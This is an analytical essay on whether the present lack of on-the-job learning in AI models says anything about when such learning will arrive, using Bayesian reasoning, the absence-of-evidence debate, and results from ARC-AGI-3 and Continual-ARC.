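# Whether the absence of human-like machine learning today is evidence against it arriving later

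## What is said to be missing, and what is inferred from it

Human-like learning means acquiring lasting new skills on the job, from little experience and partly under one's own direction, as people do throughout their working lives. Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which companies train on enormous amounts of text. By most accounts, they stop learning in any lasting way once they are in use. Some observers conclude that machines that learn as people do are a long way off. Others reply that the absence of an ability today is poor evidence about when it will arrive. Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that authors define differently, depend on which view is right.

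Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recounts a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected advanced AI to take a long time, and the others asked her what it would struggle with. She said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that his field could easily train a model for it.

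Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, accepts that such a model is feasible but objects that it would recognise macrophages only on slides prepared the way this one laboratory prepares them. The next small task, or the same task in a laboratory that prepares slides differently, would need its own training effort. A new human assistant learns the task by looking at some slides and being corrected a few times for mistaking debris for a macrophage. Patel says a job requires a hundred such judgements a day, and that they change from one day to the next.

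### How current models learn, and when they stop

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, software feeds the model a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the general form of the procedure:

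θ* = arg min_θ E_{x∼D} [ L( f_θ(x_in), x_tar ) ]

Here θ stands for the parameters, D for the data, x_in for the part of an example the model receives, f_θ(x_in) for the model's output, x_tar for the part it has to predict, and L for the size of the error. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the average error. The formula includes no way to choose which data to look for next. Engineers choose D and how to divide it into inputs and targets.

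Of the further rounds of training that follow, the most important here is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a task many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more probable. Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for this, such as ones that teach a model to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He calls this baking skills in beforehand, and the AI researcher at the dinner was offering to do the same for one more skill.

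After the company releases the model, its parameters usually stay fixed. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*" and that AI developers have outsourced learning to human experts, who must build a new model from new data when the old one no longer fits its surroundings. As a result, businesses have to guide their models over and over, as though they were new employees, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). The article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy, so it may overemphasize the problem, but its account is consistent with what researchers with nothing to sell report.

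Models adapt within a session. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes this in-context learning as the ability to adapt behaviour to examples "without parameter updates". A user who puts twenty labelled slides into a session may get decent macrophage judgements during it, but the next session starts without the slides. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a model ordinarily does not remember an earlier conversation or what the user explained in it. *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

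Software around the model can save notes and put them back into the next session, but people disagree about whether this could substitute for lasting change in the model. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, thinks it could not. He separates information, which a notebook can hold, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the 35-year-old expert she might become. In the discussion of his post he proposes an experiment: train a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it linear algebra textbooks to consult. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on them, because each sentence explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of another, and a model with fixed parameters reads every page as a beginner. A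 commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself as it goes and build on them in later steps, and that reinforcement learning could train it to write good ones. According to Byrnes, nobody had run the experiment. His examples make it plausible that notes have a limit but don't show where it is.

Fixing a model's parameters at release is mostly a choice about how to run the product, since engineers can resume training whenever they like. But new training tends to damage old skills. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* lists this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, among the main obstacles to continual learning (lasting learning after training has ended, without loss of earlier knowledge). Some companies already retrain models in use. Inc. Russia reports that the start-up Trajectory has a platform that collects feedback from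 a customer's working applications and automatically retrains an open model on it, though so far the only evidence of how well this works is the vendor's own claim. Mark Girolami, chief scientist of the firm in the Tech.eu article, also regards the inability to learn from a company's experience as mainly a matter of design and deployment, and not necessarily a fundamental limit of the architecture.

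The gap also does not amount to general weakness. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A system can apparently take part in work this difficult and still need the laboratory's slides explained to it again.

### From "absent" to "far off"

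Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him, while Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sounded more hopeful. In his December essay, Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way, training skills into them beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, "AGI is not imminent". By AGI he means, roughly, a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

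The argument makes two claims. The first is that if most work depends on skills people learn on the job, a machine that cannot learn them will not take over most work, however much it knows when it starts. The macrophage story supports this claim well. The second is that machines will continue to lack this kind of learning for years. The story is not evidence for that, because the biologist would have had the same slides to sort whether the solution was two years away or fifty.

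In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticizes a common argument that LLMs can never become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm (a basic approach to building AI that many later improvements build on), and AGI is therefore too distant to worry about. Many people dispute the premise about LLMs. Alexander grants it for the sake of argument but says the conclusion still doesn't follow, because the argument doesn't address how long it takes to find a new paradigm.

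A reader's comment beneath Patel's essay argues that even if human-like learning is ten or twenty years away at the present pace of research, models that automate most of the coding and help to analyse experiments could shorten the last five to fifteen of those years to between one and three. In the essay itself, Patel finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities will discover what human researchers have sought for most of a century. Both are guesses about the speed of future research, and neither follows from the fact that today's models do not learn on the job.

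### Never, not soon, not this way

People who say that AI "can't learn like a human" may mean that it never will, that it will not soon, or that it will not with present methods. The first claim implies the other two, but neither of them implies the first. The second and third do not imply each other either, because present methods might succeed slowly, and a new method might succeed next year.

Around 2019 the research group AI Impacts compiled *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of published arguments for the claim about methods. It defines "current methods" as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas". Most entries concern something that machine learning was bad at, such as causal models or common sense. A few concern history, and these start to make a claim about dates as well as methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks,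 whom AI Impacts quote, observed that physicists needed 99 years to detect the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted, and said he expected human-level AI to take "hundreds of years". That claim is much stronger than the claim that deep learning lacks common sense, and it needs much stronger support.

The writers whom people most often cite on human-like learning stand in different places:

- Patel holds "not soon", in a mild form: human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years, and he expects AGI within "the next decade or two".
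- Byrnes holds "not by present methods" in strong terms, since in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he says that LLMs will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", though he grants that he could be wrong; he puts the next paradigm at "probably 5 to 25 years" away and adds that nobody knows.
- Alexander rejects the inference to "not soon", and gives a 25% chance that even a paradigm shift as large as the LLM or deep learning itself will come within 3 to 5 years.
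- Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, holds "not by present methods", and told an audience in Paris in September 2026, as reported in Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence and that models which build an internal picture of the world are a better one.
- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, also holds "not by present methods", in the sense that neural networks will not suffice unless engineers combine them with explicit symbolic rules, a position that Infobae's *"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026) traces back more than twenty years.

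None of the five argues that human-like machine learning will never arrive. Their forecasts are also closer together than their authors' reputations would suggest. Patel is considered sceptical about the near term and Alexander worried about it, but Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years is compatible with Alexander's 25% chance within 3 to 5 years. Even Byrnes, the most dismissive of LLMs, does not rule out superintelligence by the early 2030s.

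"Present methods" is also an ambiguous phrase. In an interview discussed by Infobae, Marcus says that AI companies have been wrapping their models in conventional programming since late 2023 and do not like to admit it. If he is right, the hybrid he asked for is already partly here. Similarly, if a company added nightly retraining to an LLM and the result learned a job as a human assistant would, some people would count it as an LLM succeeding and others as a new method. Human-like learning would have arrived on the same date under either description.

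### When an observation counts as evidence

It is tempting to say that the lack of human-like learning today "fits" the view that it is far off. It does fit. It also fits the view that it will arrive in four years, because something that arrives in four years is absent now. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis over a rival only if it is more probable on the hypothesis than on the rival, and the size of the difference determines how much anyone should change their mind. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, then gives the new opinion from the old:

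new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

or, for hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observation E,

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [ P(H₁) / P(H₂) ] × [ P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂) ]

If you put the odds at 1 to 4 that a neighbour is away on holiday, seeing her windows dark at nine in the evening should raise them. The chance of dark windows at that hour is 90% if she is away (she sometimes leaves a lamp on a timer) and 30% if she is at home. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the new odds are 3 to 4, and the probability that she is away rises from 20% to about 43%. At three in the morning, the chance of dark windows is 90% whether she is away or at home asleep. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the same observation leaves the odds at 1 to 4.

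The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 4 to 1 that the neighbour was away would end the evening at 12 to 1 after seeing the same windows. In AI, people disagree about the starting odds. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote in 2010 that the failure of so many optimistic predictions should make people reassess their prior beliefs "in significant ways", but conceded that it was not obvious what moral to draw.

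Patel's best evidence about when a human-like learner will arrive is what AI companies spend money on, rather than the absence of such a learner today. He argues that if they expected one soon, they would not pay to teach models PowerPoint and web browsing one skill at a time. The spending should therefore be more probable if the learner is distant than if it is near. But Patel also mentions the obvious reply that building in a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it afresh for every customer, so a company might buy the same training environments in either case. To use invented numbers, if the spending has a probability of 95% when the learner is more than five years away and 60% when it is nearer, the ratio is about 1.6, which turns even odds into a 61% chance that the learner is more than five years away. If the 60% is raised to 90%, because the skills bring in revenue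 this year whatever happens later, that chance falls to 51%.

The spending is even weaker evidence than this suggests, because it shows at most what the companies believe, and they may be wrong. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes at length, drew a similar conclusion from the billions of dollars paid to experts to write questions and worked answers. He wrote that models that need so much prepared material must still lack the "critical core of learning". He said this had moved him "slightly" towards longer timelines, and a small shift seems about right.

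## Stating the missing capacity and measuring the gap

"Learns like a human" covers at least four abilities, and a system can have some without the rest: sample efficiency (how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill), retention, transfer to new tasks, and self-direction. Two people could therefore agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it learns as a person does. If a model learned to tell macrophages from debris on laboratory slides after twenty examples but later forgot how, one person might focus on how quickly it learned and the other on how soon it forgot.

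Sample efficiency is the easiest to test. A supervisor gives a new assistant and a model the same unfamiliar slides and counts the examples and corrections each needs before reaching, say, 95% accuracy. The model passes if it needs no more than a typical assistant does.

A test of retention should come after a delay and use slides that neither learner has seen, because a learner that had only memorized the old answers would do well on the old slides. The model passes if it loses no more accuracy over a month than the assistant does and has not become worse at anything it could do before.

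Transfer means that experience with one task makes the next one easier to learn. Someone who can spot macrophages under one stain learns to spot them under another faster than a newcomer does. For a model, the fair comparison is with a copy of itself that has had its memory wiped. The model passes if experience reduces the effort it needs by at least as large a percentage as it does for a person.

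Self-direction is harder to score. After a week, an assistant may realise that she keeps mistaking one kind of debris for a cell, and ask about it. Testers can withhold instructions and check whether the learner works out what it needs to know. For the benchmark in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), more than 50 industry experts wrote 120 ladders of five linked assignments in 89 professional roles. The paper sorts continual learning into five cumulative tiers by how autonomous and how broad the learning is, so passing could mean reaching a tier that everyone agreed on beforehand.

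All four are matters of degree. Retention can be zero, as it is for a model with fixed parameters that starts every session blank, but it can take many values above that. People who set different pass marks can agree on every measurement and still dispute whether human-like learning is "absent". In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as in-context learning has done since OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed how powerful it could be.

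### Intelligence as efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet made the best-known attempt to measure learning directly. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) summarizes his 2019 definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill, on tasks largely outside its experience. Priors are whatever the learner starts with. If two players with the same starting knowledge reach the same standard at a game, one after ten matches and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough data can produce it.

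*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) builds on the same idea by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Both benchmarks provide the examples with each puzzle, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to gather them.

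That player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player has to try actions, watch what changes, guess the goal and then reach it. The first level is easy and works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols so that a player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide.

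The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level,

S = (h / a)²

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median count among the people who finished that level on their first try. The foundation caps S slightly above 1 and gives zero for an unfinished level. A model that takes 100 actions where people took 10 scores 1%, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that even twice the human count leaves only 25% of the credit. Later levels carry more weight. Thinking is free, however long it takes, because only moves in the game count.

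The foundation states that humans solve 100% of the environments, but it kept an environment only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. So some untrained people can solve each game within half an hour, but many who try do not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. Whether a model has reached "human level" depends a good deal on whether it is compared with the average tester or with people who finished.

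### From 0.5% to parity in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In a five-level game, a flawless first level is worth 6.7% of the total (1/15), so a score this low means the models rarely got far beyond the opening. In July, ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, the result Four Signals discusses in *Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% on an adapter that uses OpenAI's own features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

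A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum reasoning in the standard harness. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's figure came from the standard harness.

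OpenAI had already complained about this in July. Its engineers found that the harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again, and that it dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra point the same way. Part of what looked like an inability to learn in the spring was therefore caused by the test software discarding the model's reasoning and earlier moves. The adapter is closer to the conditions people played under, since they remember their reasoning between moves, but the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

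The count of actions is more striking than the headline score. In the adapter, Astra at maximum reasoning used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says that before launch it had supposed a model might solve these games but would need far more exploration than a person. The foundation had already equated action efficiency with learning efficiency in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from that January. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

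The result has limits. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game over the benchmark's 55 semi-private environments, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most jobs. Priors are a bigger worry under Chollet's definition. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's correct colour code while solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, although the code was not in the prompt, which suggests it had trained on plenty of ARC material. The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to limit the advantage from such training. But outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data for Astra, and if the model had practised on thousands of similar games, some of its apparent efficiency would be skill acquired beforehand.

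### Whether learning within a session counts

Astra learned these games without lasting changes to its parameters. ARC Prize's replays show it inventing a compact notation for each game, in which a single line could record the lengths of several mechanisms or the order in which to move them. This is in-context learning, which some people would say is not the missing capacity.

A commenter on Patel's essay argues that sufficiently varied training might be enough for a model to work out a new situation as it goes, keeping notes for itself in a set of files. The commenter adds that a company's many copies of a model could learn a job faster than a person even if they needed a thousand times as much data, because tens of thousands of them would be collecting it at once. The commenter seems right on one point, that fixed parameters should not disqualify a system, since an employer cares whether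 a skill is available when it is needed and has no reason to care whether it is stored in the parameters or in a file.

ARC-AGI-3 gives good evidence about sample efficiency and a fair amount about self-direction, since nobody tells the player the goal. It tests retention and transfer only between the levels of one game, and people usually spend less than half an hour on a game. Human-like learning at work also includes keeping a skill for days and applying it to later tasks.

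### What survives the session

Lenton and colleagues designed Continual-ARC to measure that part. A learner gets 200 puzzles drawn from 25 rules of the ARC-AGI-1 type. Each rule appears eight times, in short bursts about thirty puzzles apart, and always with a new grid, so a stored answer is useless. The learner may request a demonstration or submit an answer, and the only feedback on an answer is "correct" or "incorrect". It loses one point for each demonstration and each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and all 16 if it fails the puzzle.

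After the stream the researchers freeze the learner and give it two exams of 100 puzzles. One uses the 25 familiar rules with new grids, and measures what the learner retained (the paper calls this memorization). The other uses 100 rules it has never met, and measures transfer. For each exam they compare its spending with that of a copy that kept nothing:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the average share of the points budget that the learner uses, and U₀ is the same average for the wiped copy. If the wiped copy uses 40% of its budget on the average puzzle and the experienced learner uses 30%, experience has reduced the share used by a quarter.

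The main subjects were two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash. Most runs used an agent harness that let the model write notes and programs for later sessions. In one set of runs, the researchers instead retrained a small add-on to Qwen's parameters between rounds. Qwen played, and the training moved its choices towards those GLM would have made in the same positions.

| Learner | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on unseen rules |
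|---|---|---|
| Qwen, keeping its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GLM, keeping its own notes | 0.25 | nothing measurable |
| Qwen, with old demonstrations replayed automatically | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| GLM, told to write, check and reuse a program for each rule | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, with retrained parameters | 0.57 | 0.29 |

The 0.07 is within the range that chance would produce. So notes could preserve a solved puzzle very well but did not make either model measurably better at the next kind of puzzle, whereas retraining did. When Qwen learned from two users with different puzzles, the saving on unseen rules rose to 0.40, and it did not rise further with four users. Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, since before training Qwen solved only 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles with the harness and 31 without it. After training it solved between 47 and 52, more than it had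 originally solved without the harness, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

This is the closest anyone has come to testing Byrnes's claim that a notebook cannot hold new ways of thinking, and it partly supports him. But it is weak evidence about the best current systems, because most runs used small models on the easiest of the three ARC benchmarks, and some of the failures came from badly designed software. For example, GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time, selected without information about which puzzle was next. As a result, GLM saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle came back. Better software would fix that without any advance in learning.

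The failures in self-direction are harder to explain away. The researchers told every model that puzzles would recur and that it would lose points for mistakes. Even so, GPT-6 Luna, a stronger model that they tried in three harnesses, saved nothing measurable until they explicitly told it to store a tested program for each puzzle. It then saved between 62% and 72% on familiar rules. A new employee who had just worked out how to do a recurring task would not usually need this advice. Qwen's retraining needed even more help because it depended on a stronger model to imitate, and the methods the researchers tried without this teacher failed.

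Continual-ARC has no human participants, so it shows how much the models improved with experience but not how far they remain behind people. Other new benchmarks are closer to real jobs. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a sequence of machine-learning research projects and measures whether what they kept from earlier projects changes where they start, what they explore and how well they finish. It also describes Continual Learning Bench, whose tasks range from software engineering to forecasting epidemics. Lenton and colleagues object that in familiar fields like these, a model may only be using what it learned in pretraining. Their abstract puzzles avoid this problem but don't resemble real jobs.

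### Whether the gap is closing

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, bases its case on sample efficiency. The author defines general intelligence as requiring the ability to learn quickly from very little new data, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. The main example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. For comparison, the author assumes that a professional player has spent 16 hours a day on the game from birth to the age of 35, or about 23 years in total. On that assumption, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much play as a person, and with realistic practice hours the ratio would be far higher.

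The AlphaStar comparison fairly illustrates how much practice reinforcement learning used to need, but it has two faults as a measure of the gap today. AlphaStar is several generations old, and the comparison ignores prior knowledge. A person new to StarCraft already knows what a map, an army and an ambush are, while AlphaStar knew nothing except StarCraft. Current models now have the advantage in prior knowledge, having read more than anyone could in a lifetime, and if their training counted as practice, they would still look far less efficient than a child. But the author's definition concerns new data, as does the biologist's problem. It would not matter in her laboratory how much a model had read before it arrived, as long as it needed only a few corrections afterwards.

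The essay says data efficiency has been improving, but "not nearly fast enough" to close the gap within a decade. On unfamiliar small games, where AI systems can now be compared directly with people, the gap in the number of actions used closed about ten months after the essay appeared. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) made a similar mistake in March when it took the best score in the ARC-AGI-3 preview competition, 12.58%, to show that AI systems lacked the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. That low score on a new benchmark was a poor predictor of how long scores would stay low.

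The essay's argument is stronger on learning between matches. Some leading StarCraft players suspected that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while it learned nothing about them. The author suggests that a best-of-five match favours the machine, but a best-of-100 match over a month would favour the human. Astra's results don't test this, because each game began with no memory of the others. There is also no series of measurements, with people as the comparison, that shows how quickly lasting learning is improving, so any claim about whether it is improving fast enough is a guess.

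### Moved goalposts

If models now match people on a benchmark built to measure learning, someone who still says they can't learn like people may seem to be changing the standard. Patel defends such changes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. AI has since acquired general understanding, few-shot learning and reasoning, each of which looked like the last obstacle, but companies still need their employees. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI was too narrow.

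This is a reasonable way to learn from being wrong. People used definitions like "can reason" as stand-ins for something they cared about more, such as doing a job. If a model meets the definition but can't do the job, the definition was a bad stand-in. It helps that Patel keeps one target fixed, 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which anyone can check and which doesn't change when a model passes a test.

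If people revise a target after every success, it can never be reached, and no result can prove a forecast about it wrong. Patel comes close to this when he predicts that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning, and that he will be saying AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z". No result could count against a forecast about unnamed requirements. By his own account, he has also been wrong several times about which ability was the last one missing, which gives him reason to doubt his latest candidate, continual learning.

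The ARC benchmarks show both a good and a bad way to move a target. The foundation behind them has replaced its test twice as models improved, and it calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target". But it also said in advance that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching human action efficiency on private games the first time a model sees them, and it said at launch that doing so would not prove AGI. When Astra beat the human baseline, the foundation announced the result and said its own hypothesis had failed, so it is entitled to build a harder test now.

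The question of the harness remained open, though. The April paper said that official scores would use no harness and that a future AGI should not need task-specific help. Since September the foundation has reported results from both the standard harness and the provider's adapter, though it still believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard one. A sceptic can therefore cite 62.7% and an enthusiast 99.9% without either breaking a rule that existed when the contest began.

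### A specification fixed in advance

To avoid this, both sides would have to agree on the whole test before anyone runs it. For work like the biologist's, they could agree that ten laboratories that have never published their procedures will each choose 40 small judgement tasks, 25 for an eight-week trial and 15 for a final exam. Each laboratory hires ten assistants who are new to the work, and the model works under the same supervisor. Every example, correction or answered question counts as one point against a learner, and a failed task counts as the full allowance.

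The model passes at a laboratory if it meets all of these conditions:

- On at least 20 of the 25 tasks, it reaches the median assistant's accuracy and spends no more points than the median assistant.
- When a task returns after at least two weeks with fresh slides, the model has lost no more accuracy than the median assistant, and a broad exam before and after the trial shows no fall of more than two percentage points in its older skills.
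- On the 15 final tasks, experience saves the model at least as large a share of points, compared with a wiped copy of itself, as it saves the assistants, compared with ten people hired that week.
- Nobody tells the model what to store or practise, no stronger model teaches it, and no engineer adjusts it during the eight weeks.

The developer may use any harness and may update the model's parameters or leave them fixed, but has to freeze the design before seeing the laboratories' tasks. The laboratories publish the cost of running the model, which does not affect the result. They also publish a separate result for each condition, so a model that learns quickly still gets credit for that if it forgets quickly. Human-like learning counts as present for this kind of work if the model passes at at least seven of the ten laboratories.

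The numbers are choices, and anyone who thinks seven laboratories are too few or eight weeks is too short can argue for more before the trial starts. After the trial, they can propose a harder test, but they can't change the result of this one.

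## What its absence today can and cannot tell apart

If a model took the ten-laboratory trial this year and failed, both sides would agree that human-like learning is absent for now, but they could still disagree about whether to expect it in 2030 or in 2080. Some people would read the failure as a sign that human-like learning is far off. Others would answer with a slogan that *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) describes as popular among statisticians, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence."

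The slogan goes back at least to the 1890s, when geologists were arguing about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most thought glaciers had carried the boulders there, but Henry Howorth proposed that Danish pirates had used them as anchors. If a glacier had brought them, he asked, where was its terminal moraine, the bank of debris left at its furthest advance? Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that a possible moraine had already turned up, and that even without one, absence of evidence would not be evidence of absence. He credited the remark to a fellow geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself counted missing evidence against a different theory, that the sea had once covered the land. He wrote that the sea would have left traces in innumerable places, but that hardly anyone had found any.

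Bell was right to treat the two cases differently, because a glacier could easily have left no moraine that anyone would find, whereas a sea covering the country would almost certainly have left many traces.

### Why the slogan is false as it stands

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009). His main example is a search for fossils of a form intermediate between two species. In his reply to Sober, Strevens gives the argument against the literal slogan in one line, where E is finding such a fossil and H is the hypothesis under test:

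P(E | H) > P(E | not H) if and only if P(not E | H) < P(not E | not H)

Under either hypothesis, the probabilities of finding a fossil and of not finding one add up to 1. So if H makes finding a fossil more probable, it must make not finding one less probable. An experiment that could support a hypothesis must therefore also be able to count against it, which Strevens calls the "risk principle."

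The principle gives the direction of the change but not its size. Suppose a palaeontologist thinks there is a 50% chance that the intermediate form existed, and sends out an expedition to look for its fossils. If the expedition would have had a 90% chance of finding a fossil if the form existed, finding none lowers the probability that it existed to 9%. If the chance of finding one was only 10%, the probability falls to 47%. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as a claim that missing evidence is usually very weak evidence of absence.

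On the reading Strevens prefers, the chance of finding the fossil depends on where the animals lived, how their remains might have turned to stone and where the expedition dug, and scientists disagree about all of these. They can agree that not finding it counts against the form having existed without agreeing how much, and Strevens thinks agreement on the direction alone is worthless. That seems too strong, because people who disagree about the exact figure may still accept a range. If they all think the expedition had between a 10% and a 90% chance of finding the fossil if the form existed, then anyone who was 50% confident that it existed should end up between 9% and 47% confident.

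Scientists often reason from missing evidence. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, lists astronomy, archaeology, biology and medicine among the fields where this is common. The philosopher Matthew Brewer defends the practice in geology because it helps researchers investigate the assumptions that connect a hypothesis with its expected evidence. Someone who takes the absence of human-like machine learning seriously may likewise ask what earlier attempts had in common. That is a good reason to investigate the absence, but it does not make a later arrival any more probable.

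People can also make the opposite mistake and treat missing evidence as support for a hypothesis. During the Second World War Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, said that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He took it to mean that a fifth column (a hidden group working for the enemy) was waiting for the right moment. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a LessWrong discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay, separates three hypotheses: an active fifth column, a secretive one and none at all. The lack of sabotage makes the active one less probable and the other two more probable. But an absence of sabotage is about equally likely under those two, so Warren needed some other reason to believe in a secretive group rather than none.

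Likewise, the absence of human-like learning today is evidence against its having arrived by now, but it doesn't change how likely any future arrival date is relative to another.

### Something unseen and something that has not happened

The fossil hunters do not know whether the thing they are looking for exists. Outsiders could be in a similar position with AI, since a company might have a human-like learner that it has not announced. The slogan and its correction apply directly to the question of whether such a system already exists, and the answer depends on how likely outsiders would be to hear about it.

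A forecaster, by contrast, usually takes it as known that no such system exists yet and asks when one will. "It had not arrived by 2026" is then a complete observation, and a more careful search for such a system would add nothing.

If human-like learning arrived in 1990, the probability that it is absent throughout 2026 is 0. If it arrives in 2030 or 2080, or never arrives, that probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1 between any two future arrival dates, and also between "later" and "never".

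### A forecast made in 1956

Suppose a forecaster at Dartmouth College in 1956, where most histories of AI research begin, gives a 40% chance that human-like machine learning will arrive by the end of 2026, a 40% chance that it will arrive later and a 20% chance that it never will. Of the 40 percentage points for "later", she assigns 10 to 2027 through 2036 and 30 to the time after that. By the end of 2026, human-like machine learning has not arrived.

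The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives her three steps: zeroing, rescaling and resetting. She sets the probability of every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the rest by the same factor so that they add up to 100% again. Here 60% of her original probability is left, so the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Finally, she adds up the new figures to get the probability of any claim that covers several possibilities, as in the last two rows of the table.

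| Possibility | In 1956 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives by 2026 | 40% | 0% |
| Arrives from 2027 to 2036 | 10% | 17% |
| Arrives after 2036 | 30% | 50% |
| Never arrives | 20% | 33% |
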